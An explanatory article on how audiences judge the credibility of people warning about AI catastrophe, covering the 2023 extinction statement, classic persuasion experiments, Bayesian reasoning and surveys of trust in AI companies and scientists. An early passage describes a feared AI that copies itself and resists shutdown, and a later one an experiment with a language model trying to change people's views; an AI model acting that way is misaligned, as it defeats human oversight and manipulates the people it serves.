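# Credibility of messengers warning about AI catastrophe

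## What makes a source credible

Source credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a speaker is knowledgeable and honest about a topic. Psychologists have studied it since the Second World War, usually with messages about ordinary controversies of the day. It has become important in the debate over artificial intelligence because a growing number of people say that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and few of their listeners can check the technical arguments themselves. The people giving this warning include prize-winning scientists, company executives, employees who have resigned, politicians, celebrities and activists.

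The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence published in May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the companies that train the most capable AI models, also signed, as did philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic specialists. The Center, a research and advocacy non-profit, noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

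People who expect an AI catastrophe generally describe two routes to it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). Someone could use a very capable AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, or humans could lose control of an AI that copies itself, resists shutdown and helps to build stronger successors. Fears of lost control usually centre on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. P(doom) is the field's slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Hinton's is 10% to 20%, Amodei's is 10% to 25%, Elon Musk's is about 20% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such an outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a figure is "just making a wild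 guess".

If nobody can calculate the risk, listeners have to decide how much weight to give the person speaking. It is easy to confuse whom people say they trust, who changes their minds and who deserves belief. Surveys record stated trust and experiments on readers can measure persuasion, but neither can establish that a speaker is right.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale, who began this line of research, divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise concerns whether the speaker is in a position to know, and trustworthiness concerns whether the speaker says what he or she believes. A speaker can have one without the other, as well-informed liars and honest but ignorant people do.

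In their most famous experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), they attributed the same articles to different sources. Students in a Yale history course read a booklet of four articles on disputed questions: the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the feasibility of an atomic submarine, the blame for a steel shortage, and the effect of television on cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and ended with the name of an author or periodical. For the submarine article, the name was either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.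 The students answered the opinion questions again immediately after reading and, without warning, four weeks later.

Only 61 students attended all three sessions, which gave the researchers 244 readings of an article to compare. When an article was attributed to a trusted source, the share of students who moved toward its position was 23.0 percentage points larger than the share who moved away. The margin was 6.6 points when the source was distrusted. Psychologists call this difference a source effect, meaning the change in belief that comes from attributing the same message to one speaker rather than another. The effect varied widely. Oppenheimer's name had a net shift of 36 points and *Pravda*'s had none, but on the future of cinemas a syndicated gossip columnist had a slightly larger net shift than *Fortune* magazine.

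Students learned the facts in articles from distrusted sources but did not draw the conclusions. They answered 3.26 of four factual questions correctly after reading an article from a distrusted source and 3.36 after reading one from a trusted source, a difference well within chance.

Four weeks later the source effect had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, so both groups ended about 12 to 14 points above where they had started. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered much of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with *Pravda* or the gossip columnist, and so no longer had that reason to reject it. This delayed gain for a distrusted source is called the "sleeper effect". This result comes from only 61 undergraduates, and later researchers have had great trouble reproducing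 the effect.

Hovland and Weiss also expected that the discount would not fade if people associated a speaker with a position so closely that they recalled the two together. That probably describes the most famous AI warners better than it describes a magazine byline from 1951. The experiment had no neutral source, so its results cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name raised agreement or *Pravda*'s lowered it.

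The general finding that credible sources are more persuasive has held up better than the sleeper effect. Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviews five decades of experiments. Studies that only compared sources tended to find the more credible one more persuasive, but studies that also varied other conditions found some cases in which it was less persuasive. Researchers have since run similar experiments with warnings about AI.

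### Two reasons to doubt a speaker

An audience may suspect that a speaker has seen only one side of a question, which psychologists call an expectation of knowledge bias. It may also suspect that the speaker knows better but won't say so, which they call an expectation of reporting bias. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated the two in a 1978 experiment, which *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes in detail.

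Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main industry threatened the local river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk its finances, or change gradually and risk permanent pollution. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some readers were told he had previously been affiliated with environmental interests, and others were told he had been affiliated with industrial ones. He spoke to company workers in one version, and to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism in another.

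Readers who learned of the lawyer's environmental background thought him sincere but believed his background had shaped his view of the facts, and he persuaded them less than the lawyer with industrial ties did. Readers who saw him tell environmentalists what they wanted to hear thought him insincere, and he persuaded them less than when he said the same thing to company workers. So a speaker can lose persuasiveness whether or not readers think him sincere. People who have spent their careers in organisations devoted to AI risk may be accused of knowledge bias without anyone doubting their honesty. An executive whose company profits from a reputation for powerful products is more likely to be accused of reporting bias.

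Wood explained the pattern with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. When a speaker's background or audience would explain his position, listeners give less weight to the facts as a reason for it. When he takes a position even though both would push him the other way, listeners conclude that the facts must have been strong. On this account, people first consider why the speaker took the position, then use the answer to judge whether he is biased, and only then decide whether to change their minds.

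By this reasoning, a statement against interest, one that would lose the speaker money, position or friends if people believed it, should be especially convincing. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the idea in 1966. According to Rozenberg Quarterly, their speaker was a criminal, and he was more persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, against his own interest, than when he argued for something that served him. Wood lists the study among nine in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and more expert, and changed more minds, than speakers who confirmed them.

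She also reports exceptions. In a 1968 experiment, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker listeners had no expectations about. Wood suspected that the effect has a limit. If a claim is very far from what listeners already believe, they may refuse to accept that the facts could have led anyone to it, and look for another reason the speaker made it. For many people, human extinction is such a claim. An unlikely messenger who warns of it might therefore seem eccentric or paid to say it, even if he would have seemed brave making a milder claim.

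Speakers can seem more credible when they don't know they have an audience, much as they can when they sacrifice their own interests. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes an experiment by Walster and Leon Festinger in which participants overheard two graduate students talking in the next room. Participants changed their opinions more when they believed the speakers did not know anyone was listening. Speakers have no reason to slant what they say for an audience they don't know about. This addresses only the suspicion of reporting bias, however, since two people talking privately can still both be wrong. More recent work by Laura Wallace, a psychologist at Ohio State University, supports treating these doubts separately. In her research, as Courthouse News reported, news sources that people considered honest could still lose credibility if people also considered them biased.

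### When the speaker outweighs the argument

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is the standard account of when people care who is speaking. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. Listeners who have the motive and the ability to do so take the central route, which means they examine the evidence and are persuaded by good arguments but not poor ones. Listeners who lack either take the peripheral route and rely on a shortcut, such as the speaker's reputation, confidence or good looks. An introductory textbook from Macmillan lists natural analytical habits and involvement in the issue as the main conditions for the central route.

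Chaiken (1980) drew a similar distinction between systematic and heuristic processing. In her experiments, readers with a personal stake in the issue responded mainly to the arguments, while readers without one responded mainly to the person making them. People also rely less on the speaker when they already have a settled view, know the subject or have heard the message many times. The effect of the source should therefore be largest when a question is new and shrink as people become familiar with it.

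Expertise can persuade by both routes. A real expert often has better arguments, and those can persuade a listener who pays no attention to titles. The 2023 statement on extinction is an unusually clear example of relying on who the experts are, since it contains no argument. The Center for AI Safety wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously, and a list of names was enough for that purpose.

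It is unclear how much the signatories' names influenced public opinion. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. But a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited on the day of publication had already found that 61% of Americans believed AI threatens humanity's future. The questions differed, so the two figures do not measure a change in opinion, though they suggest that the public was already inclined to agree with the statement.

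Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts survey respondents' reasons for disagreeing into themes, and distrust of the signatories is not among them. About 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not yet a threat. This is limited evidence that the signatories had little influence, because asking for reasons pushes people toward the content of a claim, and people are often poor judges of what swayed them. Still, the signatories' fame does not address the objection that other problems, such as climate change, are more urgent.

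### How far a warning should move a listener

How audiences react to a speaker is a question for psychology. How they ought to react is a question of probability, and Bayes' rule answers it:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(speaker warns if the danger is real) / P(speaker warns if it is not)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds describe the listener's belief before the warning, and the posterior odds describe it afterward. The speaker contributes only the fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio.

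Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning from someone who warns habitually. This person would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, perhaps out of temperament or because warning is their job. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the listener should raise the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%.

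Suppose instead that the warning comes from a reluctant speaker, who would give it with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is 15, so the odds become 15 to 9 and the listener's belief should rise to about 62%. The speaker would stay silent about a real danger 70% of the time, but this does not weaken a warning they do give, because the change in the listener's odds depends only on the ratio.

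Silence is also evidence, but unlike with warnings, the listener should learn more from the habitual warner's silence than from the reluctant speaker's. The listener's 10% estimate should fall to under 3% if the habitual warner says nothing, but only to about 7% if the reluctant speaker says nothing. Similarly, the absence of signatures from Meta's leaders in 2023 is evidence against the danger only to the extent that those leaders would have signed if they had thought it was real.

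Both parts of credibility affect the ratio between how likely a person is to warn if the danger is real and how likely they are to warn if it is not. Expertise raises this ratio, since a person who cannot tell a real danger from a false one will warn equally often in either case. Knowledge bias lowers it, even when the speaker is sincere, and so does reporting bias when the speaker gains by warning. A statement against interest is strong evidence because few people would make it if it were false.

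People seem to reason roughly this way when the stakes are modest. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments in which participants valued used cars using estimates from people who had examined them. These advisers differed in mechanical knowledge and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. Estimates from advisers who knew more about cars had more influence. But a used car has a book value, and buyers soon find out whether the adviser was right. For human extinction, there is no record of correct and incorrect predictions from which to calculate a warner's ratio.

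The listener must therefore guess the two probabilities, and the result is very sensitive to the guess. If the reluctant speaker would give a false warning with probability 0.1 instead of 0.02, the same warning raises the listener's belief from 10% to 25% instead of 62%. Most disputes about whether to believe someone who warns about AI are about the probability of a false warning. Critics who call a warning marketing or groupthink are claiming that the speaker would have given it even if the danger weren't real.

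The number of people warning can mislead a listener even more than a single warning can. If ten habitual warners reached their views independently, a listener could multiply their likelihood ratios of 1.5 each, which would raise a 10% belief to about 86%. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the listener has heard only one warning and should stop at 14%. Between these extremes, the right ratio for each new speaker is the chance that they would warn if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would warn if it were not, with both chances taking into account what the others have already said. For people who read the same papers, work in the same buildings and eat dinner together, that ratio is often only slightly above 1.

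The signatures on the 2023 list may not be independent of one another. Five of the signatories on the Center for AI Safety's page are listed as OpenAI staff and five as Google DeepMind staff, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed together with his sister Daniela, the company's president. The climate scientists and pandemic specialists add variety, but many of them presumably relied on the AI scientists for their view of AI. According to the social psychology textbook from Macmillan, agreement from a dissimilar person raises people's confidence on matters of fact more than agreement from a similar one, who may have picked up the same faulty information. A warning can be true even if its signatories share sources, but a thousand such signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations.

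The credibility an audience perceives can differ from the credibility a speaker deserves. Hovland and Weiss measured perceived credibility by asking students whom they trusted. Deserved credibility is the true likelihood ratio, which does not depend on what the audience thinks. If an engaging speaker would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should not change anyone's beliefs, while a warning from a tiresome speaker with inside knowledge may justify a large change. Even deserved credibility does not settle whether a claim is true. The reluctant speaker in the example leaves a 38% chance that there is no danger. Students who read in *Pravda* that an atomic submarine was practicable had good reason to distrust the newspaper, but the US Navy launched one in January 1954.

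## Whom people say they trust about AI

In most surveys about AI, people say they trust academics and independent experts most, and technology companies and their executives least. But pollsters ask about several kinds of trust, and news reports tend to treat the answers as interchangeable. Someone can trust a company to tell the truth about its product without trusting it to act responsibly, or want the government to regulate AI without thinking officials are good at judging a model's safety. A person who warns of catastrophe needs listeners to believe the warning, but most of these polls ask who should have power over AI or who will use it well.

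### Companies and governments

Anthropic (2026), an AI company, commissioned the largest survey. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025 and asked whether they trusted various institutions to make decisions about the development and use of AI. Forty-three percent trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies.

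With so many respondents, the national sampling error is only 0.6 points. The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one institution. The total includes people who answered "don't know", so the 85% who didn't choose AI companies did not all express distrust of them. The word "independent" probably helped the experts, since it implies that they have no stake in the outcome. Anthropic does have a stake, and although the low score for AI companies is unflattering to it, the high score for independent experts suits its proposal for mandatory independent testing.

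Trust is somewhat higher when surveys ask about businesses in general. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup runs the survey with Bentley University, whose *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the question as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The question covers all businesses that use AI, including banks with chatbots as well as companies that train the most capable models.

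*Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a still broader question from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. In November 2026, 33% of US adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about. The 15%, 27% and 33% measure different kinds of trust in the technology industry. Anthropic asked about power over AI, Gallup about how businesses use it, and Pew about general goodwill.

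Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults from 18 to 29 June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The remaining 56% chose neither or gave some other answer. Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%. Democrats also preferred it, by a smaller margin, even though Trump was president.

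Verasight also asked the same people who should have final authority when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. The government was chosen by 49%, more than on the other question, and the companies by 15%, almost the same share as Anthropic received on the other question. Many Americans seem to want the government to have the final say without being confident that it is the better judge. Support for the government was nearly the same in both parties, at 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans.

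Trust in what the government says depends heavily on who is in office. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans how much they trust information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

By 2026, Democrats were less likely than Republicans to believe federal agencies but more likely to want the federal government to lead on regulating AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. In February and March 2026, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said the federal government, rather than the states, should take the lead on regulating AI. In June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had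 done too little.

### How the question changes the ranking

In Anthropic's survey, independent experts led the federal government by 23 points. CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab found no such lead in a poll of just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, published in August 2026. According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), 40% said the federal government must set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation. With a sample of that size, the government's four-point lead could be chance, but chance would not explain the absence of a 23-point lead for experts.

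Some of the difference may come from the samples, since one covered everyone over 15 and the other, taken about nine months later, covered only young adults. The form of the question probably matters too, because people who can choose several institutions can approve of both experts and the government, while people who must pick one have to decide who has the legal authority to make rules.

Anthropic's survey shows the same contrast within a single sample. Only 20% of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71% said it should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Advocates and opponents of regulation could therefore both cite the survey accurately.

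The answer options also affect the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of American attitudes to AI. When Pew offered a middle option, 37% of respondents chose it, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. The percentages varied with the wording, but in every survey more people were negative than positive. Trust seems to follow a similar pattern. AI companies and technology leaders rank at or near the bottom whatever the question, while whether experts or government rank first depends on what pollsters ask people to trust them to do.

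### Named executives

CNBC and Generation Lab also asked their young respondents about nine technology executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Satya Nadella of Microsoft ranked highest, with 35% trusting him, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI with 31%, Elon Musk with 30% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with 29%. Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia came next, then Sundar Pichai of Google with 26% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with 24%. Peter Thiel, chairman of the data-analysis company Palantir, and Alex Karp, its chief executive, came last with 21% and 19%.

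Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. Sampling error in a poll of a thousand people is about three points, so Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are effectively tied. The poll also seems to have offered no "not sure" option, since Karp's 19% "trust" and 81% "don't trust" add up to exactly 100, as do the other pairs that Wilkins reports. Respondents who had never heard of Karp would still have had to choose, and many people probably don't trust a stranger who runs a technology company, so the low scores mix real distrust with unfamiliarity.

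Warning about AI had no obvious effect on an executive's place in the ranking. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but Altman came second and Amodei seventh.

### Scientists

People express far more confidence in scientists than in executives on comparable questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,111 US adults how much confidence they had in different groups "to act in the best interests of the public". For scientists, 77% had at least a fair amount, including 28% who had a great deal. Among Democrats, 90% had at least a fair amount, compared with 65% of Republicans.

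US adults rate AI scientists as less trustworthy than scientists in general, so that 77% should not be applied to scientists who work on AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from nationally representative samples on a scale from 1 to 5. In February 2025, 1,716 respondents rated AI scientists 2.97 for trustworthiness and scientists in general 3.56. Climate scientists scored 3.62 in November 2023.

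The gap in perceived competence was much smaller, 3.65 for AI scientists against 3.91 for scientists in general. In Hovland's terms, the public rates AI scientists almost as high as other scientists on expertise but lower on trustworthiness. AI scientists also scored lower on sharing the respondent's values (2.67 against 3.19) and on being unbiased in their own field. Their lowest score was 2.33, on whether their work avoids unintended consequences. The survey did not specify whether an AI scientist meant a professor or an employee of OpenAI, and many respondents may have pictured the employee.

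AI scientists do have the advantage that politics affects their ratings less. In 2025, liberals and conservatives were 0.28 points apart on AI scientists in a score combining all the ratings, compared with 0.85 on scientists in general and 1.32 on climate scientists. Political ideology accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. The gap for AI scientists may have widened after the public disputes between AI companies and the Trump administration in 2026.

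*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 US adults, conducted from 7 to 16 October 2025. Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but nearly the same share of each party considered AI very or extremely risky for society (48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans).

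### Who speaks and who is trusted

The people the public trusts on AI are not the ones it hears from most. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, compared the two for Carma, a media-analysis firm. Carma examined 6,006 articles about AI that 500 major news outlets published between January and June 2026, and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. It asked respondents, "When forming your opinion about AI, whose voices do you trust?" This question is more relevant to warnings than any of the American ones, because it is about whom people listen to rather than whom they would put in charge.

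Academics were the most trusted group and chief executives were among the least trusted. Nearly half of the respondents trusted journalists. Executives, however, were the most common commentators in the articles, where chief executives outnumbered academics by at least two to one. In Sanchis' summary, chief executives made up almost half of all commentators, but in the detailed chart they made up 30% and other senior executives a further 25%. Regulators made up 22% and academics 14%.

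Musk, Altman and Amodei received most of this attention, with 30%, 28% and 17% of the coverage among the ten leading chief executives in Carma's analysis. None of the three was trusted by more than about a third of the young Americans in the CNBC poll.

Carma sells this kind of analysis to companies that want a better reputation, so it benefits if clients conclude that the messenger matters. Its count also covers all news about AI, so it cannot show who delivers most of the warnings about catastrophe. Articles quoting chief executives were more positive than those quoting any other group, largely because the executives were talking about productivity and growth, and academics may well have a larger share of the warnings than of the overall coverage. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also describes the public debate as "dominated by a few powerful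 voices", but that was a premise of its survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, not a count of who speaks.

### Outside the United States

Only 400 of Carma's 6,300 respondents were American, so its ranking mainly reflects opinion in other countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, India and Saudi Arabia. The preference for academics over executives is evidently not just an American reaction to Silicon Valley. The survey had only 300 or 400 respondents per country, too few to show much about how countries differ.

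Attitudes to government vary far more. Sanchis cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, which found that most people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. The share was 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel, but people in wealthier Western countries tended to be more sceptical. People who were optimistic about AI were more likely to trust their government to regulate it. An official warning about AI might therefore meet with much more goodwill in India than in the United States, although people who trust their government to regulate AI don't necessarily believe what it says.

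People may also judge AI separately from the companies that make it. The Collective Intelligence Project surveys a global sample every other month. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more* (2026) reports that the project's respondents generally trusted AI tools but distrusted the companies behind them, and that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The 58% may reflect distrust of politicians as much as trust in chatbots.

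### Why stated trust does not predict persuasion

How much people say they trust a speaker may not match how much that speaker persuades them. Trust questions ask about a person or group in general, while persuasion depends on what a speaker says about a particular subject. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, for example, the gap in students' trust between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* was far larger than the gap in how much the two names affected their opinions.

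Believing a warning can also make people trust the speaker less. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of the risk has good reason to tell a pollster that they don't trust him to act responsibly, since he runs a company that builds the technology. The same could be true of AI scientists, whose lowest rating in Walter and colleagues' study was on unintended consequences, which is much of what the warnings are about.

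Eom and colleagues found that people with little trust in science were at least as likely to see AI as risky as people with more. They divided respondents by an index that combines trust in scientific knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Among people with low scores, 52.9% considered AI very or extremely risky, compared with 48.4% of those with high scores. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because people who doubt that technology is beneficial will tend to be wary of AI for that reason alone. But it does suggest that trust in scientists isn't the main reason people worry about AI, since many worry without much of it. The similar levels of worry among Democrats and Republicans, despite the 25-point gap in Pew's figures for confidence in scientists, support the same conclusion.

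Trust is also a poor predictor of what people want done. Walter and colleagues found that people's ideology and their ratings of scientists explained 61% of the variation in support for federal funding of climate science and 46% for science in general, but only 20% for AI research. For AI, the perceived benefits of the research predicted support about twice as strongly as the perceived credibility of the researchers. These results concern funding rather than extinction risk, but credibility may matter just as little when a scientist asks the public to support a law.

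Even a speaker everyone trusts cannot persuade people who never hear the message or who already agree with it. Researchers need an experiment to find out whether the name on a warning changes minds. In one such experiment, Verasight told only some respondents that a proposal about AI companies came from Senator Bernie Sanders.

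## Experiments that change the source of a warning

The cleanest way to measure a source effect is to show everyone the same text and randomly assign the name on it. The groups are then alike in politics, education and prior worry, apart from sampling error, so if readers who saw one name end up more convinced than readers who saw another, the name is the reason. Verasight's Sanders experiment used this design, but it tested a proposal rather than a warning.

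Every group should read the same text. If one group reads an article by Geoffrey Hinton and another reads one by Elon Musk, any difference in their reactions could come from the arguments, length or tone rather than the author. A good experiment also includes a group that reads the text with no name on it, a neutral comparison that Hovland and Weiss lacked. Researchers should also ask readers afterwards who wrote the text, because the name can't have persuaded readers who didn't notice it.

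No published experiment appears to have varied the source of a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. This is odd, given how much campaigners and their critics argue about messengers. Such an experiment would be easy to run because Hinton, Sam Altman and several climate scientists all signed the same 22-word statement in 2023, so a researcher could truthfully attribute it to any of them.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomised both the content and the source of messages about AI in a representative US survey, and measured support for regulation. The messages were about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models rather than existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) dealt with existential risk. It randomly assigned AI experts a text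 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or the magazine *WIRED*. Because each source came with a different text, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the source from the effect of the text.

Other researchers have tested catastrophe warnings by changing the message rather than the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

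A master's student at Oxford, who published the results under the name Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read nothing or one of three articles on AI catastrophe. All three described the same dangers, but one was frightening, one was hopeful and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. Readers also found this article less credible than the other two, which weakened its effect but did not cancel it. But Johanna could not randomly assign how credible people found an article, and those who already feared AI may have rated an article as more credible because it agreed with them.

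### Scientists, journalists and AI models

The closest thing to a clean test on an AI topic concerns AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA institute in Bonn, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups of about 430. One group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two read that its demand for electricity could rival that of entire countries. The two texts in each pair differed only in their source. One credited the claims to scientists and linked to a journal, and the other credited and linked to a news article.

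Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and 20.7 when it came from the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and 30.4 when it came from the news. Changing the source therefore altered each text's effect by 2 points at most.

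Before reading anything, participants said they trusted scientists much more than the news media, yet the two sources persuaded them almost equally. The group that later got no text rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and its trust in the news media at 47, and the other groups gave similar ratings.

The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the 14 outcomes. Praise for AI from scientists increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more than the same praise from the news. With 14 outcomes and two kinds of text, one or two such differences should appear by chance.

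The unfavourable text increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points when it came from scientists, which was statistically significant, and by 3.3 points when it came from the news, which was not. The difference between the two versions, about 4 points, could be due to chance in a study of this size, so the result doesn't show that scientists are better at winning support for regulation.

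Brodeur and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly 11 points on their 200-point scale. They could easily have missed a smaller one. The contrast was also mild, because the news article was itself reporting scientists' findings and neither version named anyone. A reader might react quite differently to "Geoffrey Hinton" than to "a scientist".

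In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues changed only the stated author of each message. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

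Support rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose about 1 point more with the human expert label than with the AI label (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9). The increases with the AI label and with no label differed by 0.1 points. Of those who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human label, so inattention does not explain the small differences. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label, the human expert's advantage grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. That result calls for some caution, because excluding people based on an answer they gave after reading can make the groups less comparable.

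The experiment used four policies on which few people had firm opinions, which should have made it easier for a label to matter. Two other choices made it harder. Both labels described the source as an expert, so the experiment compared a human with a machine, not an expert with a non-expert. The messages also cited evidence and expert endorsements, and readers who have just read that experts support a policy learn little from being told that an expert wrote the message.

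### When the name on a message matters

A source can make more difference when readers have little other information. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a true or false news message, attributed either to BBC News or to nobody. The BBC's name made both true and false messages significantly more credible, and people responded to a false message attributed to the BBC much as they responded to a true one.

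The outcome here was whether people believed a report, which is easier to change than an opinion about policy. A short news item also gives readers no argument to weigh. If that is why the BBC's name mattered, a statement without an argument, such as the 2023 one, should depend more on its signatories than a long essay does on its author, though nobody has tested this for AI.

An average effect near zero can also hide strong reactions in part of the audience. Vaccari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Hong Kong, in which Tsang (2021) showed people mock WhatsApp posts about the role of the Chinese police in suppressing protests against an extradition bill. Naming a source didn't change how false the sample as a whole thought the story was, but it did affect the judgment of the bill's supporters when the source was a news outlet that favoured the opposition. A polarising figure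 like Musk might produce the same pattern. Brodeur and colleagues planned to check whether people who trust scientists responded more to the scientists' version, but left that analysis for later.

Readers may also respond more to a speaker's purpose than to a job title. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people talked with a language model that was trying to change their views. Some got a general warning first and some got none, and in one of the paper's studies a third group also learned the model's specific motives. As the title indicates, the intervention gave people some protection. Gallegos and colleagues had told readers only that an AI wrote the message, and that had no detectable effect. The two papers differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that people respond more to being told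 a speaker wants something from them than to a neutral label. Critics of AI warnings likewise claim that executives and activists want something from their audience.

### Hawking, Musk and the Hugging Face incident

Two studies used famous people's warnings about AI catastrophe, but neither kept the rest of the message fixed. Alexia Georgiadis ran the first, described in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such risks. She surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions about human extinction before and after watching a video or reading an article. The material included a video of Musk's warnings, a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's, and articles from *Vox*, *Salon* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

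Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis also asked people to list the most likely causes of extinction. Overall, 40% moved AI up the list or added it, but the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

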